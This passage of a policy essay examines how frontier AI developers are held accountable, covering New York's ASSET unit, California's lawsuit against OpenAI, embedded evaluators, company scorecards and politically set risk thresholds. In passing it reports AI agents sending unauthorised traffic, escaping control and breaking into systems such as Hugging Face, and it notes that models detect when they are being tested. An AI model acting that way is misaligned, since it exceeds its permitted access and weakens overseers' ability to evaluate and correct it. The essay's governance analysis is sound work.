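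New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 and will also propose new policies. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI.

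James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, and hiring is still under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act hasn't taken effect yet, so the unit has no enforcement record under it. The unit will be able to compare the frameworks that companies publish with what whistleblowers report. DIGIT can impose some penalties itself for disclosure violations.

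The unit's technical ability will matter as much as its legal powers. The office is recruiting attorneys, who can easily spot a missing report but would need scientists to tell them whether a company had described a virology test truthfully. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will provide technical expertise to investigations across the attorney general's office, so James presumably intends to hire scientists too.

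Even a very capable unit would mostly enforce developers' own promises, because the RAISE Act gives it no standard for judging whether an honestly stated threshold is too high.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone further by suing OpenAI under laws that don't mention AI. Attorneys general from several states had already demanded answers from the company about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November, his office said OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with him.

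Bonta makes two claims. In the first, under the unfair competition law, he argues partly that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its testing was strictly controlled when it wasn't. If he wins, a company's voluntary assurances about safety could become enforceable even where no AI law requires them.

For this claim, he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the $500,000 a day that OpenAI says it is spending on computing to review past agent activity. But California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, and a million people would bring the penalty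 to $2.5 billion per defendant.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Bonta argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To decide this, a judge would have to weigh risk against benefit, which California legislators have avoided doing for frontier AI. An order requiring OpenAI to change its testing would work like a safety rule for one company, and OpenAI's competitors would probably study the order closely.

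No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is a fair criticism of the rule a judge might write, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Meta, whose systems have also broken into places they shouldn't have. The complaint is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's own conduct.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful step but points out that outsiders at most labs can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

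Giving evaluators employee-level access could solve some problems with ordinary testing. An evaluator who sees a model only for a few weeks before release has to rely on staged tests, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested. An evaluator inside the company could watch what agents do during ordinary work and read staff arguments about a release.

Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. An embedded evaluator might have raised the alarm earlier or made the same mistake. But with an outsider there, someone with no stake in the release date would also have seen the traffic.

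Both pledges are voluntary, so their consequences for a company are weak, and it could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report. A contract could fix this by guaranteeing access for several years and letting the evaluator report concerns directly to a regulator. The company then couldn't keep those concerns to itself, though the evaluator would still have no veto.

### Judging the harm and judging the rule

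Most successful ways to hold developers to account start after something has gone wrong. Bonta's suit followed a hack, and the Australian hearing followed a breach. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, announced in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, concerns alleged harm to ChatGPT users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

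Waiting until harm occurs before going to court has advantages. The court can examine actual events, victims can get compensation, and nobody has to write a detailed rule in advance. The fear of a lawsuit can also make a company careful about dangers no regulator has thought of.

Whether a rare catastrophe happens depends partly on luck, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer's or a verifier's rules are good. If a careful company had a disaster, a court could wrongly conclude that its rules were worse than those of a reckless company that got lucky.

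Companies also can't pay for the worst outcomes, and no payment helps people who have died. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Liability would give it only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a company's decisions rather than their outcomes. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. If something went badly wrong, reviewers would ask whether the company had answered warnings in writing and been honest about uncertainty. A company that had made a reasonable decision would have a defence even if it turned out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging by outcomes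 to judging surgeons by their death rates, which encourages surgeons to refuse the sickest patients.

This is a good way to review how a company applied its rules, and such a record would show who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and why. It isn't enough for reviewing the rules themselves, because a well-documented decision can follow a threshold that was far too high. Someone has to examine the threshold before any model comes close to it. Of the forums in the table, only the EU's AI Office clearly has the power to do that and act on what it finds.

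### What studies of the companies have found

Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by scoring companies in public. Three projects from 2025 used quite different methods.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight promises they had negotiated with the Biden administration, counting only what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. OpenAI's high score also didn't mean that it had its agents under control, as events the following summer showed.

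*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached only 52%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as aviation had decades to develop its methods. However, almost no company had set numerical limits on acceptable risk, one of the most common gaps, and a company can set such limits without decades of data.

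For its index, the Future of Life Institute has independent experts grade companies instead of adding up criteria. In the summer 2025 edition, they graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. The institute chose the indicators itself, so its grades are best read as informed criticism.

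All three projects mainly measure what companies write down or disclose, so they can't show whether a company with a good document follows it. Their findings can embarrass a company into publishing more, which is a mild consequence in Bovens's terms.

### A rating of "failing" on legitimacy

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines more broadly whether AI governance arrangements meet political theory's standards for legitimate authority. Rost, who runs a small institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, assessed six arrangements on the same six questions and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. Four of the arrangements are most useful for comparison here.

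| Dimension | Companies' voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | US regulation of AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: public reasons that people could accept | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: Bovens's three conditions | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Corrigibility: outside power to correct or halt a system | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strong |
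| Non-domination: affected people can contest decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: decisions at the right level of government | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strained |

To rate legitimacy, Rost asks whether an arrangement gives people reasons they could reasonably accept. But in his scoring guide, an arrangement fails if private actors make the decisions without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Almost any purely private scheme would fail by that definition, whether the company published 200 pages of explanation or none, so the rating can't show whether Anthropic's reasons are better than xAI's.

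The scoring also leaves out results. If the companies' rules prevented every serious accident for 30 years, they would still fail on legitimacy. This is defensible, since good results don't give someone a right to rule. But Rost's scale is built on the view that results don't count toward legitimacy, so it can't be evidence for that view.

By the time Rost's paper appeared in April 2026, California could fine a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI had made binding commitments to two attorneys general. Rost nevertheless says no outside body can impose consequences on the companies. His main example is Anthropic's revision of its policy in May 2025, and he treats SB 53 as a law about reporting. "Strained" would be a fairer accountability rating for companies covered by SB 53 or by such commitments. He is largely right about American law on thresholds, though.

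Rost did all the rating himself, using his own framework, and calls his conclusions hypotheses for other raters to test. He also suggests that legitimacy is harder to achieve as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. He concedes that the evidence for this is thin, because the companies' commitments cover the most capable systems and also have the weakest institutions, which makes the two factors hard to separate. The medical regulator does well partly because it has had a century of practice and can order recalls.

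His rating of the EU AI Act is probably more useful. Elected legislators passed the Act, yet he calls its legitimacy strained, partly because private standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical requirements. Democratic approval of a general goal doesn't automatically extend to the detailed rules.

### The case for trusting experts

The best argument for letting experts write the rules is that people mainly want to survive, and experts are more likely to keep them alive. Nobody votes on how thick an aircraft's wing should be, but passengers accept the engineers' decision because planes rarely crash. This is an example of what Scharpf calls output legitimacy.

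The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on experts can be rational even when we can't follow their reasoning, because other experts check it. Elections are also a crude way to control technical detail. Few voters will choose a candidate because of a virology threshold, and a legislator who set one without understanding the tests could block useful medicines or give the public false confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both held back models when no law required it.

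Giandomenico Majone, who wrote about European regulation in the 1990s, argued that independent experts could legitimately decide questions where a good answer makes nearly everyone better off, while politicians should decide questions that create winners and losers. Preventing an AI-enabled epidemic looks like the first kind, since almost nobody gains from an epidemic.

This argument is weaker for thresholds than for tests and safeguards, because the results that are supposed to justify trusting the experts can't be seen until a catastrophe happens. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested other signs that an expert deserves trust, including agreement among experts and a lack of conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do poorly on both. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while other researchers think the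 danger is remote. The companies' experts also work for businesses that earn money from releases.

### Why acceptable risk is a political choice

Experts who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what to do. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research and save 20,000 lives, but would also create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected deaths are 10,000, so releasing the model would save more lives on average. Someone could still reasonably refuse to release it, because such an epidemic could wreck whole societies, or because the people who would die never agreed to the gamble.

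The example also shows why Majone's distinction favours politicians here. Preventing an epidemic benefits everyone, but deciding how much risk to run in exchange for new medicines and company profits creates winners and losers, because patients and shareholders get much of the benefit while everyone bears the risk. The political theorist Robert Dahl considered the general question of whether people with superior knowledge should govern, and argued that the authority of democratic decisions doesn't come only from competence.

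British nuclear regulation offers a precedent. After a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish how much risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after public comment. It proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers still designed the reactors and estimated the risks, but they no longer decided privately how much risk was too much.

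The Bank of England divides its work in a similar way. Since 1997, the government has set the inflation target and the bank's experts have been free to choose interest rates to meet it. The experts answer to elected politicians for the result. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why, and members of parliament can question the governor about it.

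A legislature could do the same for frontier AI by setting a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe and requiring developers to explain publicly how they stay below it. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, so developers would still have to use judgment, and a national limit would leave out people abroad who share the risk. But developers already make this judgment without any public limit. With one, a parliamentary committee or an embedded evaluator could check whether a company's threshold was low enough against something other than the company's own policy.
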